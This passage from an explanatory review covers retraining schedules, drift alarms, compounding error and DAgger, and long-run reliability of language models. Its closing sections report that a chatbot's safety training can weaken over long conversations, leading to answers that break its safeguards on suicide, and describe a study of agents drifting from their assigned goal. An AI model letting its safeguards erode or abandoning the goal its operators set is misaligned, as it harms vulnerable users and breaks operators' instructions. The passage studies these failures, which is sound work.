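This result supports scheduled model replacement less than it may seem to, because the restarted algorithm learns after every period, whereas a frozen model learns nothing between releases. The interval b is therefore more like a training window than an operating window. Restarts are also not essential. Besbes and colleagues get the same rate from gradient descent without restarts, using a fixed step size chosen to suit V/T. In both methods old data lose their influence, suddenly with restarts and gradually with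 fixed-size steps.

Both need a good estimate of V. In one of the paper's examples, the decision-maker assumes a constant budget when the true budget grows like T^(1/4), which leads to regret of order T^(11/12) instead of the T^(3/4) that the correct schedule gives. Over a million periods, again ignoring constants, regret is about 0.32 per period instead of 0.03, because the restarts come only a tenth as often as they should.

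The measure of change also matters. The budget counts the largest change in loss for any action, even one nobody would take. In simulations from *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_p,q-Variation Measures* (2017), restarts tuned to a finer measure always had lower regret, though the simulated problems were built to suit that measure.

*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) applies a similar argument to web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. If an agent learns from a window of its last W attempts, each change to the environment falls inside at most W windows, so the drift summed over all windows is at most W times the drift budget.

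### The direction of the shift

Total variation and variation budgets measure the size of a shift. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, also accounts for its direction. If a detector's score depends heavily on payment size and barely on the time of day, a small rise in payment sizes can do more harm than a large shift towards evening shopping.

Let r(t) be a frozen model's expected loss at time t, and let T now be the length of its operating window. Landers defines *volatility* as the variance of r(t) over the window and proves that

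volatility ≤ (β²T / π²) · ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t) Ẋ_t‖² dt.

Here Ẋ_t is the velocity of the inputs, and J(X_t), the *Jacobian*, lists how strongly the model's score responds to a small change in each input. Their product is how fast the score moves. The constant β limits how much the loss can change per unit change in the score. If the score moves at a constant speed c, the standard deviation of the loss is at most βcT/π, so halving the operating window T halves this limit. A team can also lower c by training a model that is less sensitive in the directions the team expects the inputs to move.

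Landers tested this on a public dataset from 16 gas sensors whose readings drifted over three years. The models had to identify five gases from 128 inputs. He trained them on the first two of ten batches and chose settings on the next three. He estimated four directions of drift from these five batches, then ran the frozen models on the last five. Lower loss and volatility are better.

| Training method | Loss in use | Volatility | Accuracy |
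|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.151 | 0.646 | 57.6% |
| Less sensitive in the four drift directions | 1.244 | 0.340 | 68.0% |
| Equally less sensitive in all directions | 1.267 | 0.021 | 50.3% |
| Mainly the drift directions, slightly in the others | 0.987 | 0.179 | 66.0% |

Choosing four directions at random gave an average loss of 2.117, hardly better than standard training, so the gain came from finding the right directions. The evidence from a second dataset, on electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, is weaker because random directions did about as well as the estimated ones.

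A model can have low volatility and high error. The model with the steadiest loss was also the least accurate, and a model that is always wrong has no volatility. The bound also leaves out concept drift. Even under covariate shift, it can fail if inputs move into a region where the correct answer is different or harder to predict, because the loss can then change while the model's score stays the same. Landers adds a term for this effect. In 400 simulated runs with such a change, the original bound failed every time and the extended bound always held.

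### Where the bounds stop helping

Abrupt jumps make the hΔ bound useless. If a new registration page moves the distribution by 0.2 in one day, Δ has to be at least 0.2 to cover that day, and after five days the bound allows any loss. The restart bound covers jumps, but only by averaging the regret they add over the whole run. With restarts every 10,000 periods, a jump of 0.2 can add 4,000 to the regret. Over a million periods that averages only 0.004 per period, but all of the added regret falls on the people who use the system before the next restart.

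Retraining straight after a jump may not help much either. If the old examples have become useless, a model with d = 100 has a statistical error of about 0.32 after 1,000 new examples and 0.10 after 10,000. Collecting 10,000 examples takes ten days at 1,000 payments a day, plus the wait for labels. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test that uses only the data to decide whether enough examples have arrived since a change to make retraining worthwhile.

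Not knowing Δ is a bigger problem for the operating window than for the training window. Mazzetto and Upfal's method can choose how far back to look because it can compare past data. The loss during the next operating window depends on changes that have not happened yet, and a calm year does not rule out a sudden change next week. Even past changes are hard to measure in total variation, which, as Mohri and Muñoz Medina note, nobody can estimate both accurately and efficiently from a limited sample. A team can make a reasonable guess at Δ from past changes, but hΔ is then a forecast rather than a guarantee.

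The bounds are also less useful for rare inputs that can cause large losses. A change of 0.001 in total variation can raise average error by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it can make a one-in-a-million input about a thousand times more common. If the largest possible loss is M instead of 1, the bound becomes M·hΔ. Suppose most mistakes cost the card company a few dollars but the worst could cost a million. With Δ at 0.001 a day, the bound allows one day's drift to raise the expected loss per payment by as much as $1,000, which is too high to be useful. Shortening the window from a week to a day divides the bound by seven, but a payment that causes a million-dollar loss may still arrive on the first day.

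## Choosing when to retrain: fixed intervals, drift alarms and cost forecasts

When deciding how often to retrain, a team has to weigh the computing and staff time that each new version takes against the losses from letting a model age. It can retrain on a fixed schedule, wait for a drift alarm, or forecast the losses from keeping the old model and retrain when they are large enough to justify it.

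### The cheapest fixed interval

Suppose that each retraining costs c, and that the extra loss from an ageing model starts at zero after each retraining and grows by δ every day. Over an interval of τ days, the extra loss climbs from 0 to δτ and averages δτ/2. The average cost per day is therefore

c/τ + δτ/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −c/τ² + δ/2, to zero gives the best interval,

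τ* = √(2c/δ).

Say the card company spends $2,000 on each retraining, and its daily fraud losses rise by $40 for each day since the last retraining. The best interval is √(2 × 2,000 / 40) = 10 days.

| Interval | Retraining, per day | Ageing, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,000 | $20 | $2,020 |
| 7 days | $286 | $140 | $426 |
| 10 days | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 14 days | $143 | $280 | $423 |
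| 30 days | $67 | $600 | $667 |

The total cost changes little near the best interval. Doubling or halving the interval raises the cost by only 25 percent, and because of the square root, the company would have to misjudge c or δ by a factor of four to be that far off. It can choose a weekly schedule for convenience and add almost nothing to the total cost.

The formula leaves out label delay and retraining latency because changing the interval does not affect them. Together they make every version 33 days staler. If losses grow at the same rate throughout, this costs 33 × $40 = $1,320 a day under any schedule, more than three times the $400 that the company pays at the best interval.

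The same formula works for sudden changes. Suppose fraud changes abruptly once every 100 days on average, and each change costs the company $4,000 a day until the next retraining. On average a change comes halfway between two retrainings, so it costs $4,000 × τ/2. Spread over 100 days, that is $40 × τ/2 a day, exactly as before. (This ignores the occasional interval with two changes.)

An alarm could do much better here. If a company retrained only after real changes, it would spend $2,000 every 100 days, an average of $20 a day. Each day it took to notice a change would add $40 to that daily average. The company would still spend less than with the best schedule if it noticed changes within nine and a half days and had few false alarms, each of which wastes $2,000. With steady drift, an alarm has no such advantage, because a well-chosen schedule already retrains at the right times.

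### How an alarm works

The simplest alarm is an error threshold. The system records whether each prediction was right and starts retraining when the error rate over the last few hundred predictions exceeds the threshold. The team has to set the threshold high enough that a chance run of errors doesn't trigger the alarm, but low enough to trigger it before the model loses a lot of accuracy.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, looks for a change in the error rate instead of a particular level. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007, and it works as follows:

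1. Add each new result to a window, as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, trying many different places for the split.
3. Compare the error rates of the two parts. If they differ by more than chance would explain, raise the alarm and discard the older part.

In the original version, the difference has to exceed

ε = √(ln(4n/p) / 2m),

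where n is the number of results in the window, p is the tolerated rate of false alarms, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ for parts of n₀ and n₁ results. With 500 results split into equal halves and p = 0.002, ε is 0.235. The error rate would have to rise by more than 23 percentage points between one half and the other to set off the alarm.

### A trial of schedules and alarms

Dasari compared a fixed schedule with both alarms in 3,933 simulated deployments. Each artificial stream contained 10,000 examples, and the drift began halfway through. Under abrupt drift the correct labelling rule changed all at once, under gradual drift it changed over 1,000 steps, and under recurring drift it switched back and forth every 1,000 steps. Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times in total. The table gives the average accuracy of frozen models after the drift began.

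| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. The error threshold performed best under recurring drift, probably because it could respond soon after each switch, while the schedule lined up with the switches only by chance. Its lead of about 4 points was not statistically significant.

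The result for abrupt drift is surprising, since an alarm should help most there. The error threshold failed because it went off too early. Dasari averaged the error over 200 predictions and set the threshold at 27 percent, against a normal error rate of 23.8 percent. An average over 200 predictions varies by about 3 points by chance, so about one window in seven would exceed the threshold without any drift. When latency was low, the policy used up its allowance of retrainings before the drift began.

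Slower retraining happened to fix this problem. Only one retraining could run at a time, so a long latency limited how many false alarms the system could act on. Under abrupt drift, the error threshold's accuracy rose from 49.3 percent at low latency to 71.7 percent at high latency, about the same as the fixed schedule's. A team could get the same benefit by setting a minimum wait between retrainings. The threshold's poor average is therefore better evidence about noisy alarms with a fixed allowance than about alarms in general.

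ADWIN had the opposite problem and sometimes missed real changes. After the abrupt change, a frozen model's error rate rose by about 27 points, from 24 to 51 percent. This was only slightly more than the 23.5 points that the original formula requires, so a little random variation could hide the change. In Dasari's runs, ADWIN detected the abrupt change on some streams and missed it on others. Gradual drift was even harder to detect, because if the error rate climbed steadily over 1,000 steps, the two halves of a 500-result window would differ by only about 7 points.

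Neither fault is easy to fix by tuning. On the public fraud dataset that Dasari rejected for the main trial, ADWIN used its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. He attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which made the error rate very volatile.

The fixed schedule also had the highest average accuracy on both real datasets. On network intrusion detection with frozen models, it reached 84.4 percent, against 75.8 for the error threshold and 71.2 for ADWIN. On loan defaults it led ADWIN by only about one point, 70.4 to 69.2 percent, and the error threshold reached 66.7. This evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of runs, because Dasari added artificial drift to both datasets and arranged each into only three different streams. Most of the 3,933 runs repeat the same few streams with different budgets and latencies.

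### When the model keeps learning

Dasari also ran the trial with incremental updating, and the choice of policy made almost no difference. On the artificial streams, average accuracy was 77.1 percent with the fixed schedule, 77.2 with either alarm and 77.4 with no full retraining at all. By his criteria, the difference between policies was large enough to matter in practice in 44 of 54 comparisons with frozen models, but in none of the 54 with incremental updating.

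The model had usually adapted before any policy started a full retraining. A full retraining could do slight harm, because it used only a small store of recent examples and discarded what the model had learned from older ones. On the loan data, the incrementally updated model reached 71.5 percent without full retraining and 70.2 percent with full retraining on the fixed schedule.

Incremental updating was useful in itself, but the benefit varied by task. It added about 12 points over the best policy for frozen models on the artificial and network data, but only about 1 point on the loan data.

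These results come from a linear classifier that received the correct answer immediately after every prediction. With the card company's 30-day label delay, incremental updating would cut the largest gap between the newest labelled payment and the one being scored from 40 days to about 30, so most of the staleness would remain. A large neural network may also respond differently to small updates and full retraining, and Dasari did not test one.

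### Forecasting the cost of an old model

Neither alarm accounts for the cost of retraining. An alarm can correctly detect a change that is too small, or affects too few predictions, to justify a new version.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, a model trained on the whole market will make more errors on new sales data, but retraining it will hardly help those customers. The paper's method, CARA, therefore gives more weight to errors on examples that resemble the customers' questions.

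For a question q, a model M and a batch D of labelled examples, CARA calculates

ψ(q, D, M) = average over (x, y) in D of sim(q, x) · loss(M, x, y),

where sim(q, x) is close to 1 when q and x are similar and close to 0 when they are not. CARA adds up ψ over all current questions, first using the newest labelled data and then using the data on which M was trained. The difference is the *staleness cost*. Subtracting the second sum prevents unnecessary retraining when customers simply start asking harder questions and the correct answers have not changed.

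The operator then expresses the cost of retraining in the same units. In one of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's examples, the operator considers five seconds of training time to be worth 150 wrong predictions. There are three versions of CARA:

- The threshold version retrains when the current staleness cost exceeds a limit.
- The cumulative version adds up the staleness cost since the last retraining and retrains when the total exceeds a limit.
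- The periodic version retrains at a fixed interval.

CARA replays past data and picks the limit or interval that would have had the lowest cost. Even the periodic version therefore takes costs into account, but it can't respond to anything that happens after the interval is chosen.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared each policy with an *oracle*, the lowest-cost schedule possible, which they worked out afterwards from the full data. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the threshold version cost 8 percent more than the oracle on electricity prices, 6 percent more on flight delays and 26 percent more on forest types. ADWIN cost 286, 86 and 74 percent more on the same three datasets. Never retraining cost only 17 percent more than the oracle on electricity prices, so most of ADWIN's 20 retrainings there were wasted.

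These figures favour CARA, because they measure cost with the same staleness formula that it minimises. ADWIN had higher average accuracy than CARA on all three datasets, by 4 points on electricity, 2 on flights and 14 on forests, though it retrained far more often on two of them. Whether the extra accuracy was worth having depends on whether the staleness formula reflects the harm that errors cause.

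### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

CARA estimates how stale the current model is now. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, also predict how accurate future models would be if the team trained them. They divide the deployment into T periods and choose the schedule that minimises

α · (number of retrainings) + sum over t of the error rate in period t.

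The cost ratio α is c/(eN), where c is the cost of retraining once, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. If a company makes 1,000 predictions per period, each error costs $2 and retraining costs $1,800, then α is 0.9. Retraining once then costs as much as getting 90 percent of one period's predictions wrong.

Sometimes a rough calculation is enough to show that retraining can't pay. Let L be the most that training one period later can change the error rate on any period's data. Suppose a schedule already contains r retrainings. One more can make the model at most T − r periods newer and can help in at most T − r periods, so it saves at most L(T − r)². If that is less than α, it costs more than it saves. Regol and colleagues conclude that the best number of retrainings satisfies

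r* ≤ T − √(α/L).

With T = 8 and L = 0.02, the limit is 1.3 retrainings for α = 0.9 and 5.8 for α = 0.1. But the published formula can be one too low. With one period left, L = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a retraining can save 0.10 at a cost of 0.05, but the formula allows none. The argument supports a limit of T + 1 − √(α/L) instead.

In practice, nobody knows L exactly, and an estimate from past data may be too small. The bound can also be loose. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, though the oracle stopped retraining once α reached about 0.5.

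To choose actual dates, Regol and colleagues use a small forecasting model:

1. Train one version on each past period and test it on that period and later ones. In their experiments this gives 21 error rates.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and a measure of recent change in the inputs.
3. Use the regression to forecast the error rates of current and future versions, with a range of uncertainty around each forecast.
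4. Estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current version. Retrain if its cost is lower at the 95th percentile, a deliberately cautious comparison.
5. Add the latest results to the data, fit the regression again and repeat the decision in the next period.

They tested the method on seven datasets: electricity prices, flight delays, restaurant and hotel reviews, game reviews, wildlife photographs and two artificial ones. Its average cost over a range of cost ratios was lower than that of versions of CARA and three alarms on six of the datasets. CARA had a slightly lower average cost on flight delays. The table gives the results for electricity prices.

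| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% significance level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Regol and colleagues' forecaster | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Oracle | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

When retraining was expensive, the forecaster nearly matched the oracle, but only because both hardly ever retrained. CARA never retrained either, so on identical data its cost would have equalled the oracle's. Their costs differed by 0.10, probably because of variation between trials, so the forecaster's gap of 0.01 from the oracle is too small to interpret.

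The case with a low retraining cost is a better test of timing. The forecaster beat the alarms and CARA but cost 16 percent more than the oracle and retrained less than half as often. Regol and colleagues did not include a policy that retrained in every period. If such a policy had matched the oracle's accuracy of 83 percent, it would have cost 8 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.17 = 2.16, less than the forecaster. When retraining costs little, a team may therefore do better by retraining at every opportunity than by building a forecaster.

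The forecaster requires a value for α, which is hard to estimate, but on the one dataset where Regol and colleagues tested the effect of getting α wrong, only a large error raised the cost by more than 1 percent. The interval formula is similarly insensitive to estimation errors. A bigger limitation is that each test covered only eight periods, too few to show how the method handles rare changes or long seasonal cycles.

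### Timing releases after a sudden change

A team that knows when a change has happened can also choose how to space the releases that follow. Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, consider a company that trains a model centrally and sends copies to customers' devices. After a sudden change, the central model improves quickly at first and then more slowly. The devices do not benefit until the next release, and the company can make only a limited number of releases.

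If the company releases the new model immediately after the change, the model will have barely begun to learn. If the company waits too long, customers are stuck with a bad model, and another change may come before the release. It is usually best to release several versions soon after the change and then leave longer gaps between releases.

Suppose changes come at random, 100 days apart on average, and the central model's loss falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20 days after a change. With up to three releases per change, Beytur and colleagues' optimality conditions place the releases about 12, 31 and 66 days after the change. The devices' loss then averages 26 percent of its level just after a change. If the releases are instead evenly spaced after each change, with the same average number per change, the loss averages 35 percent of that level.

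In Beytur and colleagues' simulations, the best timing cut average loss by up to 43 percent compared with a periodic schedule with the same release rate. The reduction was up to 39 percent for a second pattern of changes and smaller for a third, in which the time between changes varied less and the model learned more slowly.

They also ask when a company should spend a limited training budget. If a new situation becomes more likely to end the longer it has lasted, the company should train at full speed straight after the change. If a situation that has lasted a while is likely to last much longer, as with some social trends, the company should wait before training, because many new trends will disappear before a model trained on them is useful.

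All these results assume that the company recognises every change immediately and has data from the new situation at once. The 43 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the gain from good timing than to the gain a real alarm would produce.

### Late labels and slow retraining

Late labels slow every policy's response to a change. If the card company's fraud patterns change on 1 June and complete labels take 30 days, a retraining on 8 June contains no fully labelled examples of the new fraud. An alarm based on complete labels cannot go off before July. An alarm based on inputs could go off sooner, but only if the inputs change too, and it may also go off for harmless covariate shift.

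Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, include this delay in their tests. Their policy retrains only if an alarm has gone off, enough new labels have arrived and the model's accuracy has measurably fallen. In their standard set-up, labels arrive 800 examples late, and the policy waits until 70 percent of a 2,700-example training window is labelled. It can therefore retrain no earlier than about 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 examples after a change. Release checks take another 3,700 examples, so if changes come less than 6,390 examples apart, the new version enters full service after the next change has begun.

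When retraining latency exceeds the planned interval, the schedule also loses some retrainings, because one is still under way when the next comes due. Dasari's schedule of one retraining every 500 steps lost about half of its 20 retrainings this way at a latency of 520 steps. Planning one every 520 steps would have allowed about 19. If the card company planned to retrain every two days but had a latency of three, it would retrain only every four days. A three-day schedule would give it more new versions.

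Accuracy fell less than one might expect from the number of lost retrainings. When latency rose from low to high, the fixed schedule's accuracy fell by less than 1 point under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift it fell by 4.9 points, because a delay of 520 steps took up half the time before the next switch. ADWIN lost more of its opportunities to retrain, using 23 percent of its allowance on average at high latency, against 83 percent for the fixed schedule.

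### Why the studies favour different policies

The studies reach different conclusions about the best policy largely because they differ in how they count the cost of retraining and in how easy the changes they test are to detect.

| Study | Limit or price on retraining | How the policy learns of a change | When labels arrive | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasari, frozen models | 5, 10 or 20 in total | Alarms on noisy errors | Immediately | Fixed schedule, except under recurring drift |
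| Mahadevan and Mathioudakis | A price for each retraining | Errors on each new batch | With each batch | CARA, on cost |
| Regol and colleagues | A price for each retraining | Forecasts from past periods | After each period | Forecaster, on six of seven datasets |
| Beytur and colleagues | A maximum release rate | Knows at once | Immediately | Releases timed from each change |
| Sadeghian and colleagues | A price for each retraining | Alarm plus measured loss of accuracy | 800 examples late | Depends on the price |

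Under Dasari's rules, a false alarm does no harm until the retraining allowance runs out, and then the model may go without retraining when it needs it. If each retraining has a price instead, a false alarm wastes some money but does not prevent retraining later. Beytur and colleagues assume perfect detection, so their timed releases have no false alarms. Their result is compatible with Dasari's. Timing releases from a change is valuable if the team can detect the change, but the alarms Dasari tested often failed to do so.

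Sadeghian and colleagues varied the cost of retraining on eight real data streams and five made by adding artificial changes to them. At low costs, policies that retrained frequently tended to do better, though no policy ranked significantly above or below the one with three conditions. At higher costs, the three-condition policy beat a simple alarm, regular retraining and no response on four of the 13 streams, each only within a limited range of costs. It had mixed results against an alarm that also accounted for cost.

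The choice of measure also affects which retraining policy ranks higher. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* replayed loans from 2010 to 2018 and found that performance varied less from year to year when the model was retrained only after marked drift than when it was retrained every year. Retraining after drift cost about 73 percent less, with a modest loss in the ability to rank borrowers by risk. But a consistently mediocre model does well on a measure of year-to-year variation. Dasari measured accuracy on loan data of the same size and period and found a small advantage for the fixed schedule. The first paper also chose its drift thresholds after comparing 23 policies on the same nine years, so a lender choosing in advance should expect a smaller benefit.

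A regular schedule is the safer starting point for a frozen model whose changes are hard to detect. The interval formula can set the schedule, and an alarm with a minimum wait can trigger extra retraining between scheduled dates. Dasari suggests testing this combination but did not test it.

### When the interval hardly matters

Some models need so little retraining that its timing barely affects their accuracy. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting models on 28,298 series of daily Walmart product sales and on weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. He compared retraining at intervals from a week to several months with no retraining for a year.

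Going a year without retraining raised the error of the sales forecasts by less than 5 percent for every model except one. On the weekly data, less frequent retraining even improved the forecasts slightly. Zanotti attributes these results to stable demand patterns in both datasets.

The models' inputs probably helped too. A retail forecaster receives recent sales, so its forecasts can follow a rise in demand without retraining. A fraud detector also receives recent information, such as a cardholder's average spending, but this doesn't indicate that a certain kind of payment has become suspicious.

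The result was less favourable for forecasts of a range, such as "between 20 and 60 units", which got worse on the Walmart data as the retraining interval grew. This happened with every model Zanotti used, though the difference was negligible at short intervals. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) summarises his work as evidence that less retraining benefits both accuracy and cost, which is too simple for range forecasts. A shop that uses the top of the range to decide how much spare stock to keep has more reason to retrain than one that orders according to expected sales, which might safely go a year without retraining.

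## Drift that a system causes within a single run

A system that takes a series of actions can leave its training distribution even if the world hasn't changed since training, because each action affects the next input. Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying an expert's laps. If it turns slightly too late, the car ends up near the edge of the road, where the expert never drove. The program has no examples of recovering from there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from anything in the training data. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

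Frequent retraining on new expert laps wouldn't help much, since those laps contain no recoveries from mistakes either. Developers can instead interrupt the run and return the system to familiar conditions, or train it on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

### How errors multiply, and what a reset saves

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and *imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert. Suppose that a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs, and that each step has a cost between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's extra cost over T steps can grow with the square of T.

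Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert would. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at that step of the expert's runs. In the worst case everything goes wrong from then on, which adds at most T − t + 1 to the cost. Summing over all steps gives

extra cost ≤ sum over t of ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ εT²,

because T − t + 1 is never more than T, and the ε_t add up to εT.

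Suppose something returns the system to familiar states every h steps. Each stretch between returns is then a separate run of length h, with an extra cost of at most εh². There are T/h stretches, so the total extra cost is at most (T/h) · εh² = εhT.

The table uses ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000. The last column gives the expected number of wrong steps if a mistake makes every step wrong until the next reset.

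| Resets | Bound on extra cost | Expected wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 368 |
| Every 50 steps | 50 | 25 |
| After every step | 1 | 1 |

A reset has this effect only if it restores familiar conditions. If half of the resets in the middle row failed, the expected number of wrong steps would rise from 25 to about 66. The restored state must also suit the current stage of the task. If the car were put back on the starting line every 50 steps, it would stay on familiar road but never finish a lap.

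The number of mistakes can grow quadratically with the number of steps, even in very simple tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as the input for the next. By his formula, an error rate of 0.001 leads to about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

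### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gives the policy examples of how to recover. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the expert's states and actions.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert can take over some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole run stuck.
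3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each recorded state.
4. Add these states and actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the combined data and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The steering program would now have examples from the edge of the road, each labelled with how an expert would steer back. The labels have to come from someone who knows the right action, because retraining on users' reactions to the system can reinforce its mistakes.

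To see why the extra cost can now grow linearly, suppose the policy controls the first t steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step adds to the cost only if it makes a mistake there. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over on the next step, and let ε be the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Each extra step adds at most u times the policy's error rate at that step, so handing over all T steps adds at most uεT.

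If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. But if the car can drive off a cliff, from which even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again.

The guarantee also assumes that some policy in the class can match the expert well on all the states collected. A model too simple to learn both normal driving and recovery will have a high ε however many rounds it gets. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the expert must label new states in every round, which is expensive if the expert is a person.

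Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person steered the first lap, and each further round added about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds, the policy no longer fell off the track. With ordinary imitation learning, extra laps by the expert did not improve the policy. For both policies, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. These resets limited the damage from each fall but did not prevent later ones.

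In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The ordinary imitator therefore never learned what to do when pressed against one, and often got stuck. DAgger's policies reached such positions during training and learned to get free. The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. Each prediction affected only a small part of the next input, the identity of the previous letter, so errors could not compound as much.

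Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to language models that fix software bugs. A larger model served as the expert. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the expert or the learner would act, and the expert's share of turns fell as training went on. The expert supplied the correct action for every turn, including those on which the learner had acted.

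| Share of bugs fixed | 4-billion-parameter learner | 8-billion-parameter learner |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the expert's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

They also measured how much the smaller learner's choices differed from the expert's in situations the learner had reached itself. With ordinary copying, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The later rise is what one would expect if the model kept getting better at matching the expert on the expert's runs while its own runs led to different situations. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant in which the learner starts each run and the expert finishes it.

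### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model's *context* is the text it reads before producing each reply. This includes the model's earlier replies, so a mistake in one reply becomes part of the input for every later one, even though the weights stay the same. The obvious way to reset the system is to start again with an empty context.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this effect with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a list of words with a number beside each. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If each turn succeeded independently with probability p, the number of turns that a model could complete with probability s would be

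H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with a constant 99 percent accuracy on each turn would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors by turn 15, so its accuracy on individual turns was falling as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of past mistakes by rewriting the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and testing the models at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and making models larger did not remove the problem.

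Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped the models that did not reason first, much as a reset should. But this works here because the running total contains everything the model needs. If that total is wrong when the earlier turns are deleted, the final answer will be wrong even if the model makes no further mistakes.

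The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models could keep a count by adding 1 at each turn, over runs where they failed to keep the running sum.

### Limits on conversations and tasks

Microsoft added session limits to its new Bing chatbot in 2023 as a quick remedy after long conversations had caused problems. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, it did so because very long sessions could confuse the model. It allowed 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the context and start a new topic.

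The limit had little effect on most users, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon relaxed it anyway. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* describes the increase from 10 turns per session to 15.

Two years later, OpenAI acknowledged a more serious problem with long conversations. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), parts of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI later reported that an updated model was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for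 mental health conversations*. Without the equivalent figure for short conversations, we can't tell whether the model is still less reliable in long ones.

Developers can also give an agent a fixed number of turns for a whole task. This restricts how far the agent can stray, but it may run out of turns before it finishes. Before training, the smaller learner in Li and colleagues' study failed to submit a fix for 48 percent of the bugs, and in about half of those cases it had used up its turns. After DAgger training, it failed to submit a fix for only 2 percent. A limit that is too tight for a weak agent may give a better one enough turns.

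### Goals and personas in long runs

An agent can also drift away from its assigned goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told each agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but first to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, return to its original goal and sell its high-emission shares.

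The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps.

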